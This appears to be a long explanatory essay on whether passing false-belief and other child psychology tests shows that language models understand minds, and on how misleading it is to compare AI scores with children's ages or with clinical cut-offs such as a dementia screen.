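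Their summary of ten tests is also less decisive than their conclusion. They rate role-play as consistent with three results and inconsistent with none, with seven undecided. They rate a stable tendency as consistent with nine, but that hypothesis allows the prompt to change how the tendency appears, so few results could have contradicted it. They also left Gemini 3.0 Pro, the version with the most extreme scores, out of the controlled sessions and used the faster Gemini Flash instead.

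The behaviour may still be harmful. A distressed person who turns to a chatbot is likely to have a warm and personal conversation with it, and the study's warm sessions produced more than four times as many emotional themes per answer as the neutral ones. The study included no such users, so it can't show how they would react. But a developer who tests a mental-health chatbot only with neutral questions could miss most of the emotional answers. Developers can look for these answers in supportive conversations without deciding whether the chatbot has anxiety.

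## Does passing a false-belief test show an understanding of minds?

A false-belief test has right and wrong answers, so a model can't pass it by agreeing with every item or by choosing the most likeable reply. Psychologists use the test to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Researchers have argued since February 2023 about whether a pass means the same thing for a language model as for a person. The models they first argued about are now obsolete, but most of the reasoning applies equally to newer ones.

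### Two stories about a mistaken belief

Kosinski used two kinds of false-belief task. In one, the unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, Leila leaves her keys in her coat pocket and takes a shower. While she showers, Tom moves the keys to a bowl by the door and leaves for work. The test-taker must say where the keys are and where Leila will look for them when she wants to go out. The keys are in the bowl, but Leila will look in her coat, because she didn't see Tom move them. Anyone who answers that she will look in the bowl has confused what they know with what Leila knows.

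The unexpected-contents task uses a misleading container, such as Sam's bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". An experimenter might show a child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets, then ask what another child who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

A correct answer to one such story is weak evidence, because simple rules also produce it. In the revised study, Kosinski therefore added true-belief controls, versions of each story changed slightly so that the character's belief is correct. The table shows the controls for the popcorn story and the answers that two simple rules would give.

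| Version of the story | Correct answer | Rule: repeat the label | Rule: the character is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag stays closed, label "chocolate" | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Sam opens the bag and looks inside | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |
| Bag stays closed, label "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |

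Both rules pass the original story and fail at least two of the controls. The transfer stories have similar controls, in which Leila watches Tom move the keys, hears about it from him, or comes back after he has borrowed them and returned them to her pocket. Kosinski also reversed every version, so that the bag held chocolate and was labeled "popcorn". This catches a model that favors one of the two words.

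### Why GPT-3.5's score fell

The final version of Kosinski's study, published in PNAS in November 2024, has 40 tasks, 20 on contents and 20 on transfer. Each task has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, its three controls, and reversed versions of all four. The model gets two questions about each scenario, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that had first seemed to match nine-year-olds, solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-olds. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

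Part of davinci-003's drop came from changes to the stories. Kosinski revised them after reviewers recommended removing possible confounds, and the score fell from 90% to 60%. (The final version gives the starting score as 90%, not the 93% of the first preprint.) Adding the controls then lowered the score to 20%. For GPT-4, both changes together lowered the score from 95% to 75%. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* quotes different scores, 35% for davinci-003 and 90% for GPT-4, which probably come from an intermediate version of the tasks.

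The drop from 60% to 20% looks like proof that davinci-003 had been using a simple rule, but stricter scoring could also explain much of it. Without the controls, a task had two scenarios and four questions. With them, it had 16 questions, and one mistake was enough to fail. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$p^4 = 0.60 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.88, \qquad p^{16} = 0.60^4 \approx 0.13.$$

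If the controls were no harder for a model than the original stories, its score would therefore fall from 60% to 13%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in particular stories, which would make the drop smaller, so the reported 20% fits either explanation or a mixture of the two. Kosinski does not report the effect of all-or-nothing scoring separately. Scores for each type of scenario would help distinguish the explanations, because a model that repeats the label fails the open-bag control every time, while one that makes occasional mistakes fails all versions about equally often.

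The strict scoring makes a lucky pass very unlikely, since a model guessing between two words would get all 16 answers right about once in 65,000 tries. The models are also unlikely to have memorised these exact stories, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the originals in August 2021 and the models' training data ended before September 2021. The models had probably seen many similar stories, but Kosinski argues that adapting a remembered solution to the controls and reversals would itself take something like theory of mind.

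Kosinski's argument from correlated scores is weaker. Across the 11 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, which he takes as a sign that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But most of the models solved no tasks, and the few that solved any were the largest and newest. Scores on almost any two language tasks would correlate strongly across such a group, much as scores on different benchmarks can correlate because both rise with training compute.

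The most direct evidence in GPT-4's favour comes from giving it the popcorn story one sentence at a time. Given only the information that the bag was full of popcorn, GPT-4 completed the sentence about Sam's phone call with "popcorn" 98.8% of the time. "Chocolate" became more likely once the misleading label appeared, and almost certain once it was clear that Sam did not look inside. In this story, at least, GPT-4's answer depended on what Sam could see.

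### Ullman's altered stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), released within weeks of the first preprint, changed two of Kosinski's stories in ways that should change the answer. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer on two questions about each story. The first question was what the character believes or thinks. The second was what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating in the popcorn story, and where the character will look for the cat in the other.

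| Change to the story | Wrong on first question | Wrong on second question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The box and the other container are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
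| Mark has told John he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model favoured the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the second question about the transparent bag, where it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. An earlier draft of Ullman's paper reported a wrong answer there too, because a double space in the prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word. Since one extra space can reverse an answer, a result from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model does or doesn't understand minds.

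The eight changes are good evidence that GPT-3.5 did not solve the original stories by reliably tracking what Sam and John had seen and heard. Its answers look more like a habit of naming the label or the object's first location. The changes don't show how often the model would fail on other stories, and they test only one model. Some of the altered stories are also ambiguous. In the phone-call version, John believes Mark's message about moving the cat, but the story keeps the original line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader who took that line literally could defend the wrong answer.

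Kosinski objects that Ullman picked two tasks out of 40 and wrote eight scenarios that the model failed. He compares these failures to a few white swans, which neither prove that there are no black swans (tasks that a model can solve) nor show what share of swans are black. Ullman had anticipated this objection with an example about multiplication. If a machine gets 100 problems like 5 × 5 right but completely fails at 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and claim that it multiplies with over 99% success, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method.

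Kosinski and Ullman are arguing about different claims. Ullman's eight hand-picked failures can't establish GPT-3.5's success rate, so Kosinski's objection holds against anyone who uses them to estimate it. But nobody disputes that the model solved many tasks, and the disagreement is about how it solved them. On that question, Ullman's examples are more informative than its average score, because a general ability to follow what people know should still work when the bag is transparent.

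Natalie Shapira and others soon addressed the complaint about hand-picked cases with a larger study, which applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories. With transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each correct 18.8% of the time, so Ullman's result was evidently not just due to two unlucky stories. Random guessing would have scored 50%, which means the label was biasing both models towards the wrong answer.

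Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* also did worse on the altered stories, although the models did much worse than people. "Trivial" was therefore too strong a word for the changes, and a fair comparison needs human scores on the same altered stories.

### The inference that GPT-4 did not make

A score of 18.8% does not reveal what went wrong. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues looked for the cause by adding one missing inference at a time. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model then chooses whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version. They preregistered the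 first six versions in the table and added the last two after seeing the results, by which time the GPT-3.5 model was no longer available.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" container | 19% | 20% |
| Transparent container that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
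| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Kosinski suggested that a model might fail Ullman's stories because it lacks the concept of transparency. The second and third rows count against this, since explaining the word did not help. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, whether she looked before or after reading the label, so the models' errors did not come simply from repeating whatever came last.

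GPT-4's score rose to 90% when an added sentence included the words "recognizes what is inside". That sentence also put more distance between the label and the question, but a sentence of the same length about recognising the label brought the score only to 27%. The words "visualizes what is inside" brought it to 56%, so mentioning just any mental activity was not enough either. GPT-4 had apparently failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it.

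Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match surface patterns, because their successful version resembles Kosinski's original stories no more closely than the failed one does. This is reasonable, but telling the model that Anna recognises the contents comes close to telling it what she believes. The 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use a stated mental state to work out what Anna likes, but with the 20% result, it often failed to infer what she knew from what she could see. Pi and colleagues call that inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

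The same difference may explain why GPT-4 did so much better on Kosinski's controls than on Ullman's changes. In Kosinski's open-bag control, Sam opens the bag and looks inside. In Ullman's transparent-bag version, the reader has to work out that she sees the popcorn. Both sets of stories test whether a model can tell a true belief from a false one, but only Ullman's require it to infer what the character has seen.

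### Credit the model or discard the test?

Kosinski's first preprint confronted psychologists with an uncomfortable choice. Either language models now have theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists have used for decades do not measure it. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. When people solve false-belief tasks, psychologists accept this as evidence of theory of mind.
2. Some language models solve the same tasks.
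3. The same behaviour is equally good evidence, whoever or whatever produces it.
4. So either these models have theory of mind, or the tasks are not good evidence of it in people.

The second option is more plausible than it may sound. In 2000, long before anyone gave these tasks to ChatGPT, the psychologists Paul Bloom and Tim German argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task to test for theory of mind. But most psychologists still use it, which makes it harder for them to reject the first option.

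Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Kosinski defends it with Alan Turing's observation that people never check whether others really think, and politely assume it from how they behave. He also answers John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who replies to Chinese messages by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Kosinski agrees that this person doesn't understand Chinese, but compares them to a single neuron. If a tiny room of this kind replaced each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and did exactly the same job, he thinks the whole brain would still understand Chinese. He then imagines building this network one room at a time. At some point it can produce language and solve false-belief tasks, and eventually it becomes a complete copy of the brain. He argues that theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way, and leaves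 readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

This is a good argument against the view that no artificial network could ever have theory of mind, but Ullman doesn't hold that view either. It doesn't show how close any particular model is to having theory of mind. For example, a network that only filters spam also has far more than one neuron and far fewer than a brain, and nobody thinks it has theory of mind.

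Ullman's first reply is to deny the second step, since GPT-3.5 failed when the stories changed. This reply was bound to weaken as models improved, as Ullman expected. The more lasting reply denies the third step, because people judge minds partly by what they know about the process behind the behaviour. It is rude to ignore a passer-by who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a motion detector that plays the same words. Similarly, a psychologist can trust the test with children and still doubt that a model that passes understands minds, because the model has far more language to learn from than a child does.

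The same point applies to Hu and colleagues' robot, which passes the mirror test by raising its arm at any red dot. The test works for children because a child without self-recognition would have little reason to reach for its own forehead. The robot raises its arm because its engineer built it to respond to red dots. Its pass therefore doesn't show that it recognises its reflection or that the test is invalid for people, though the engineer announces that one of these must be true.

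How good a pass is as evidence depends on how often test-takers of that kind would pass without the ability. This is presumably rare for a four-year-old who has never heard such a story, but nobody knows how common it is for a model whose training text includes thousands of stories about mistaken beliefs, and probably papers about the tests as well. The third step therefore fails, and psychologists can keep using the test without crediting the model with the ability.

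Rejecting the argument does not show that models lack theory of mind. Sceptics also have to say what result would count as evidence of the ability, or their scepticism can't be tested. Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption against the ability, partly because people readily see minds where there are none. Ullman also declines to publish a systematic set of altered stories, because developers could train a model on it. Both positions are understandable, but together they leave few ways to detect the ability from a model's answers, even if the model has it.

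### Matching answers and matching computations

One way out is Hu and colleagues' distinction between matching people's answers and matching their computations. Some people who say that a model "has" theory of mind make a still stronger claim, which is that the shared computation uses a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. This is close to the original meaning of the term. On this view, a person has something like a small causal model of other people, and can run it in reverse to infer a mental state $M$ from an action $A$:

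$$P(M \mid A) \propto P(A \mid M)\,P(M).$$

Suppose Leila comes out of the shower and walks straight to the bowl. Before she moved, there was a 5% chance that she knew about the keys. If she knows, she will go to the bowl first 95% of the time, and if she doesn't, 10%. An observer should now put the probability that she knows at $0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.095) \approx 33\%$. Someone with a working theory of other people can make this inference as well as predict where Leila will look, whereas a rule such as "people look where they left things" gives only the prediction.

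Ullman's altered stories indirectly test a model's computation, because different computations should give different answers once the stories change. Hu and colleagues think researchers should concentrate on computation, since nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They recommend tests that vary the situation but keep the principle the same. In one called AGENT, a system might learn from examples of a character who saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on a character who can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

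One difficulty with their proposal, which they partly acknowledge, is that psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. People may reason with a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states. Until that is settled, researchers can't say whether a model does the same thing. They can still find out whether a model's method is a shallow trick or generalises, which is the more important question for most purposes.

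### Looking inside the models

In their PNAS letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for the approach that researchers use with animals. No single experiment has settled whether chimpanzees understand minds. Researchers have gradually built a case by ruling out alternative explanations and combining different kinds of evidence. Pang and colleagues welcome Kosinski's controls but want tests of further alternatives, such as associative learning. Kosinski appears not to have published a reply.

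Researchers can change a language model's internal state and see what happens to its answer, which is much harder to do with a chimpanzee. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using very short stories about the colour of a cup. In one type, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. In another, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think it is blue.

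The researchers designed these stories so that shortcuts would fail. They varied the order of events, so a model that always repeats the last colour is wrong half the time. They also included two colours in stories where a model could otherwise have answered correctly by copying the only colour mentioned. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a small model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the story contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

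Steele and colleagues looked for where a model stores the believed colour by running it on a "blue" story and replacing a small part of its internal state with the same part from a "red" story. This changed the answer to red, but it also changed answers about the real colour almost as strongly, so this part of the state stores a colour without marking it as a belief. A different part, active when the model reaches the question, determines whether it answers with the believed colour or the real one. Changing that part switched the answer between the two colours already in the story.

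These results rule out the simplest explanations of how the models answered questions about these stories, at least for the open models of about 7 billion parameters that the researchers examined. The models distinguished belief from reality, and changing which painter a character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. However, the stories came from only a few templates. Steele and colleagues also take no position on whether such internal states count as beliefs.

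*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026) tests whether the mechanism models use to solve false-belief tasks is specific to reasoning about minds. The researchers wrote matching tasks in three domains. In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and its owner drives it to another after she leaves. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third version uses Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` doesn't change `b`, so `b` is out of date, like Alice's belief. If the command is `b = a` instead, the two stay identical.

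The researchers then measured how much each attention head contributed to the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. One group of heads, in the middle layers, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Across all 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for out-of-date beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with that for code.

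The correlations could simply reflect surface similarities between the tasks, so the researchers also took the model's internal signal for "out of date" from one domain and added it while the model answered questions in another. The signal from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from code was 75% as effective. Transfer to photograph questions was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect, and the code signal had 23%.

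This is evidence against the idea that the model has only memorised false-belief stories, since memorising a story about Sally and her marble would not help with Python. It also suggests that the model's computation differs from the human one. In people, the brain's right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many neuroscientists take as a sign of machinery specialised for reasoning about minds. The researchers looked closely at only two models and three story templates, and they note that a belief-specific mechanism could exist alongside the one they found.

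A model that passes by using a general mechanism may still understand something about belief. Understanding that a belief can go out of date, as a photograph can, is a real part of understanding belief, and it is most of what a false-belief story requires. But understanding minds also involves understanding desires, deception and changes of mind, which have no equivalent in a photograph. For these models, a pass is better evidence that they can keep track of outdated information than that they have the much wider ability that "theory of mind" suggests.

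### More models and harder stories

Most of the early studies tested a few models from OpenAI, whose training data are secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 192 unexpected-transfer passages in which the character either sees the move or misses it. For each passage, they compared the probabilities of the two locations:

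$$\log P(\text{old location}) - \log P(\text{new location}).$$

If a model is sensitive to what the character knows, this number should be higher when the character doesn't see the move. It was clearly higher for 14 of the 41 models. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, barely above chance, and the best reached 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but even models with about 70 billion parameters scored no higher than 73.4%.

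People would probably also score low under Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring. If they answer 82.7% of single belief questions correctly and make mistakes independently, they will get all eight belief questions in one of his tasks right only $0.827^8 \approx 22\%$ of the time. This is a rough guide because the two studies used different stories, but it shows why a score of 20% under all-or-nothing scoring cannot be compared directly with children's average scores on single tasks.

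Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models gave the old location more often when the question was what John *thinks* than when it was where he *looks*, whether or not he had seen the move. This is probably because people often write "John thinks" when John may be wrong. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. The effect of wording may explain part of Ullman's result for the transparent bag, where GPT-3.5 chose "chocolate" when the question used "believes" but not when it was about what Sam loves eating.

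Larger commercial models do better on standard tests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false-belief tests. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reports adult-level results on nested questions, such as what one character thinks another believes. Results on altered or newly generated stories vary widely, even for a single model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered all 60 of Steele and colleagues' questions about Carol and the painted cup correctly. A 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and others generated stories with many entrances, exits, messages and moves, and searched for the ones that were hard for models. GPT-4o scored 9% on those stories.

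These two results are compatible. The cup stories state who saw whom, so they don't require the inference that GPT-4 missed with transparent containers. Sclar and others selected their stories for difficulty, so the 9% score doesn't indicate how well GPT-4o does on ordinary ones. It does show that a model that solves short stories perfectly may still fail on longer ones.

None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still fail where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a pass on them would now prove little. A better test would use new stories in which a character's knowledge has to be inferred from what they could see or hear, with true-belief controls and scores from adults on the same stories. If a current model did as well as the adults, Ullman's original reason for doubting GPT-3.5 would no longer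 apply to it. Finding out whether it reached its answers as people do would still require studying its internal workings, which outsiders can't do while the companies keep the weights secret.

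## Comparing AI scores with children's ages and clinical cut-offs

Researchers sometimes report an AI system's score as an age, as Kosinski did when he compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds. If $m(a)$ is the average score of children aged $a$ on a test, the age equivalent of a score $s$ is the age at which

$$m(a) = s.$$

"Performs like a six-year-old" means that an AI system's score on a test equals the average score of six-year-olds on that test. The match does not show how the system would do on other tests or how it reached its answers.

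### One system with three ages

In this invented example, a system takes three tests for which the makers have published average scores by age.

| | Vocabulary (60 questions) | False-belief stories (20 questions) | Mental rotation (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 4 | 20 | 8 | 21 |
| Age 6 | 30 | 14 | 25 |
| Age 8 | 38 | 17 | 29 |
| Age 10 | 45 | 18 | 32 |
| Age 12 | 51 | 19 | 34 |
| The system | 51 | 14 | 21 |

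The system scores like a typical 12-year-old on vocabulary, a six-year-old on false beliefs and a four-year-old on mental rotation. The average of these ages is a little over seven, but a typical seven-year-old would get about 34 vocabulary questions right, compared with the system's 51, and about 27 rotation questions, compared with its 21. If each rotation question has two options, guessing would get 20 right on average, so the system's rotation score is hardly better than chance.

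One more correct answer can also raise the age equivalent much more on one test than on another. Between the ages of 10 and 12, it adds four months on the vocabulary test. On the false-belief test, going from 17 to 18 correct answers adds two years.

### What a child's score implies

A teacher who hears that a child performs like a six-year-old can infer that the child can probably count to 20, describe what happened yesterday and play a simple board game. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, call theory-of-mind tests "quick probes" for people because decades of research have linked the scores to many everyday social and cognitive abilities. They say researchers are only beginning to find out what a good score implies for a language model.

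Some of the links in children exist only because children develop in many ways as they grow up. Suppose that, among children aged 4 to 12, false-belief scores and the number of adult teeth each correlate at 0.8 with age and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so a false-belief score would be a fairly good guide to a child's teeth. This link wouldn't apply to a chatbot, which doesn't grow up. Someone who reads that a chatbot understands minds "like a nine-year-old" may well assume that it can also keep a secret or sort out a quarrel between friends, and that inference could rest on the same kind of link. Other links may exist because one ability supports another. Those might carry over to a model, but researchers would have to check each one.

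During training, language models can develop abilities in an order that would also make sense for a child, without coming to understand stories as a child does. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of the open Olmo2 models saved at different points in training. The models generally learned to report simple facts about a story, such as where an object ended up, before they could answer false-belief questions about it. But when even the best model tested, with 13 billion parameters, was asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was, its answer depended partly on what the other character knew.

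### Eleven models and 73 children

Van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 language models with children in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged seven and eight took two tests:

- The simpler Sally-Anne story works like the one about Leila's keys, and the harder one asks where Sally *thinks Anne* went to buy ice cream.
- The Strange Stories contain lies, jokes, sarcasm and other remarks that don't mean what they say. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them.

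The 36 children aged nine and ten took the Imposing Memory test, which has true-or-false questions about long stories. Some questions are about nested mental states, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where a shop was.

The researchers tried to limit the benefit of memorised answers by giving the models three versions of each Sally-Anne and Strange Stories item: the original, one with new names and objects, and a new story that posed the same problem. They also used their own version of the Imposing Memory test, which they had never published.

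Most models scored below the children overall, while GPT-4 scored well above them. Many models beat the children on the simpler Sally-Anne story, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on the harder one, and even those two fell well below the children when the harder story was completely new. On the Strange Stories, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, and rewriting the items barely changed the larger models' scores. On the Imposing Memory test, almost every model except GPT-4 did worse than the children.

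The children's scores show how much an age comparison depends on the way researchers give the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.45 on the simpler Sally-Anne story and 0.225 on the harder one, although psychologists usually expect children to pass the simpler kind from about the age of four. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers. They also had to explain each answer, and the explanation was worth two of the three points, so a child who knew where Sally would look but typed nothing under "Why?" scored 0.33. Typing isn't an obstacle for a language model, so beating these children on the Sally-Anne stories is less impressive than it sounds.

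The format mattered for the models too. One of the 11, davinci-003, scored low on the Sally-Anne stories, although Kosinski had first compared it with nine-year-olds. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because they asked open questions, while Kosinski had the model complete a sentence.

They acknowledge that their samples were small and covered few ages, and that the testing conditions were not ideal. They also don't claim that the successful models have theory of mind in the way people do. All the results date from spring 2023, so they don't show how current models perform.

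### Psychologists dispute these tests for children too

Bloom and German gave two reasons for abandoning the false-belief task. The first is that passing it takes more than theory of mind. A child must also follow the story, remember where things were and understand the question, so a child who fails may still understand beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues' study added another demand, typing.

Their second reason is that theory of mind involves more than reasoning about false beliefs. A two-year-old who fails the false-belief task may still understand that somebody wants a biscuit or is only pretending to sleep.

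The age at which children pass a false-belief task depends on the version. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models trained on the kind of language that small children hear, cites research in which performance on standard versions changes between the ages of three and five. On a version that needs no spoken answer and measures what infants expect to happen, even 15-month-olds seem to anticipate behaviour based on a false belief, although psychologists disagree about what those results mean. Rivière and colleagues cite research in which false-belief scores had only limited links to related measures and later outcomes in people. That conflicts with van Duijn and colleagues' more favourable view of such tests. It also makes it doubtful that a set of social abilities can be inferred from one score, even for a child, whose parents a psychologist can also ask.

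### Giving picture tests to current models

Most child psychology tests use pictures, and newer models can take them in that form. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. It used six multiple-choice tests already validated for children: vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, mental rotation and matrix reasoning (finding the missing piece of a pattern). Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

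The results resemble the invented example above. The larger models did well on vocabulary and sentences, and GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one analysis. But every model was close to chance on mental rotation, which involves telling a rotated shape from its mirror image, and even the best models had difficulty with matrix reasoning. Tan and colleagues do not convert these scores into ages, and no single age would fit them all.

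Their analysis of individual questions reveals another problem with age equivalents. Leaving guessing aside, the model that they use for most of the children's tests gives the probability that a child of ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ as

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}.$$

A child with $\theta = 0$ gets an addition question with $\delta = -1$ right 73% of the time and a fraction question with $\delta = 1$ right 27% of the time. An AI system with those two figures reversed would have the same expected total, and so the same age equivalent, but a parent who trusted it with addition because "it does maths like an eight-year-old" would often get wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that, relative to their overall scores, children did better than the models at addition and worse at multiplication and fractions. The models did worst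 on mathematics questions that required counting objects in a picture.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models with children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. They collected 388 visual puzzles that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. They gave a 20-question version to 20 children of each age. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. On the full set it got 49.7%, while 16 adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%.

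On a 20-question test, a gap of 20 percentage points is only four questions. If a model can solve half of all such puzzles, its score on 20 random ones has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20} \approx 11$ points, so another selection could easily have put it closer to either age group. The children all came from a single school population, as Chen and colleagues note. Scores also varied widely between puzzles, which the overall score doesn't show. Gemini, for example, got 83% on one line-tracing task and 21% on counting stacked blocks.

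These scores went out of date within months. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 65.7% on *BabyVision* for a model with 27 billion parameters, up from 28.9% for its predecessor. The new model scored 85.6% with a tool the team abbreviates as "CI", probably a code interpreter.

A score can also rise without any change to the model. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, enlarged the pictures without adding information, so that fine details covered more of the small patches into which a model divides an image. This raised Kimi-K3's score from 55% to 74%. When the model could also zoom in on parts of the picture, it scored 81%, but only 58% if it was set to low reasoning effort. The 19-point gain from enlargement is about as large as the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds, although that gap comes from the shorter test. Reports of a model's visual age should therefore include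 the size of the pictures. Tan and colleagues resized theirs to 512 by 512 pixels, and another size might have changed their results too.

### When an age comparison is useful

The best argument for age comparisons is that people understand them immediately. A score of 49.7% means little to someone who hasn't seen the puzzles, whereas "better than three-year-olds but worse than six-year-olds at these 20 picture puzzles" is clear and, for the children tested, accurate. The comparison also shows that the puzzles need no special education, which makes a failure more informative.

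The comparison is stronger if the model also makes the same mistakes as children of that age. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k d_k \ln\frac{d_k}{m_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the share of children who choose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the share of the model's answers that do. It is zero when the two match exactly. Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose one particular wrong picture, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that is also right 60% of the time but makes most of its errors on a picture that few children choose, with shares of 60%, 5%, 5% and 30%, has a divergence of 0.45. A model with shares of 70%, 22%, 4% and 4% is more accurate than the children, but its divergence is only 0.02.

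On tests of mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were most like those of the less able children, who were often younger, while the larger models' answers were more like those of the more able children. Comparing a small model with a young child on these tests therefore reflects the answers it gave as well as its total score. The pattern did not hold for vocabulary or matrix reasoning.

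The comparison becomes misleading when the name of the test is left out. The Decoder reported the *BabyVision* results under the headline *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The headline could be true of particular puzzles, but a reader would not guess from it that the best model had beaten the average three-year-old overall.

### A dementia screening test for chatbots

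Clinical tests add a cut-off, a score below which a doctor suspects a problem. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. The medical journal *The BMJ* published the study in its Christmas issue, which traditionally carries playful research. The maximum score is 30, and doctors generally consider 26 or more normal, according to Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia*. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The chatbots did worst on visual tasks and tests of empathy. Dayan and colleagues concluded that almost all of them showed signs of mild cognitive impairment.

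The scores may well be correct, but the diagnosis does not follow from them. A cut-off is useful because researchers have compared the scores of people whom doctors had diagnosed by other means with those of healthy people. Suppose that 90% of people with mild impairment and 15% of healthy people score below 26. In a memory clinic where 30% of patients are impaired, the probability that a patient with a low score is impaired is

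$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.15} = 72\%.$$

In a group where only 5% are impaired, it is 24%. Nobody can do this calculation for chatbots, because no group of chatbots has an independent diagnosis, and it isn't clear what a healthy chatbot would be.

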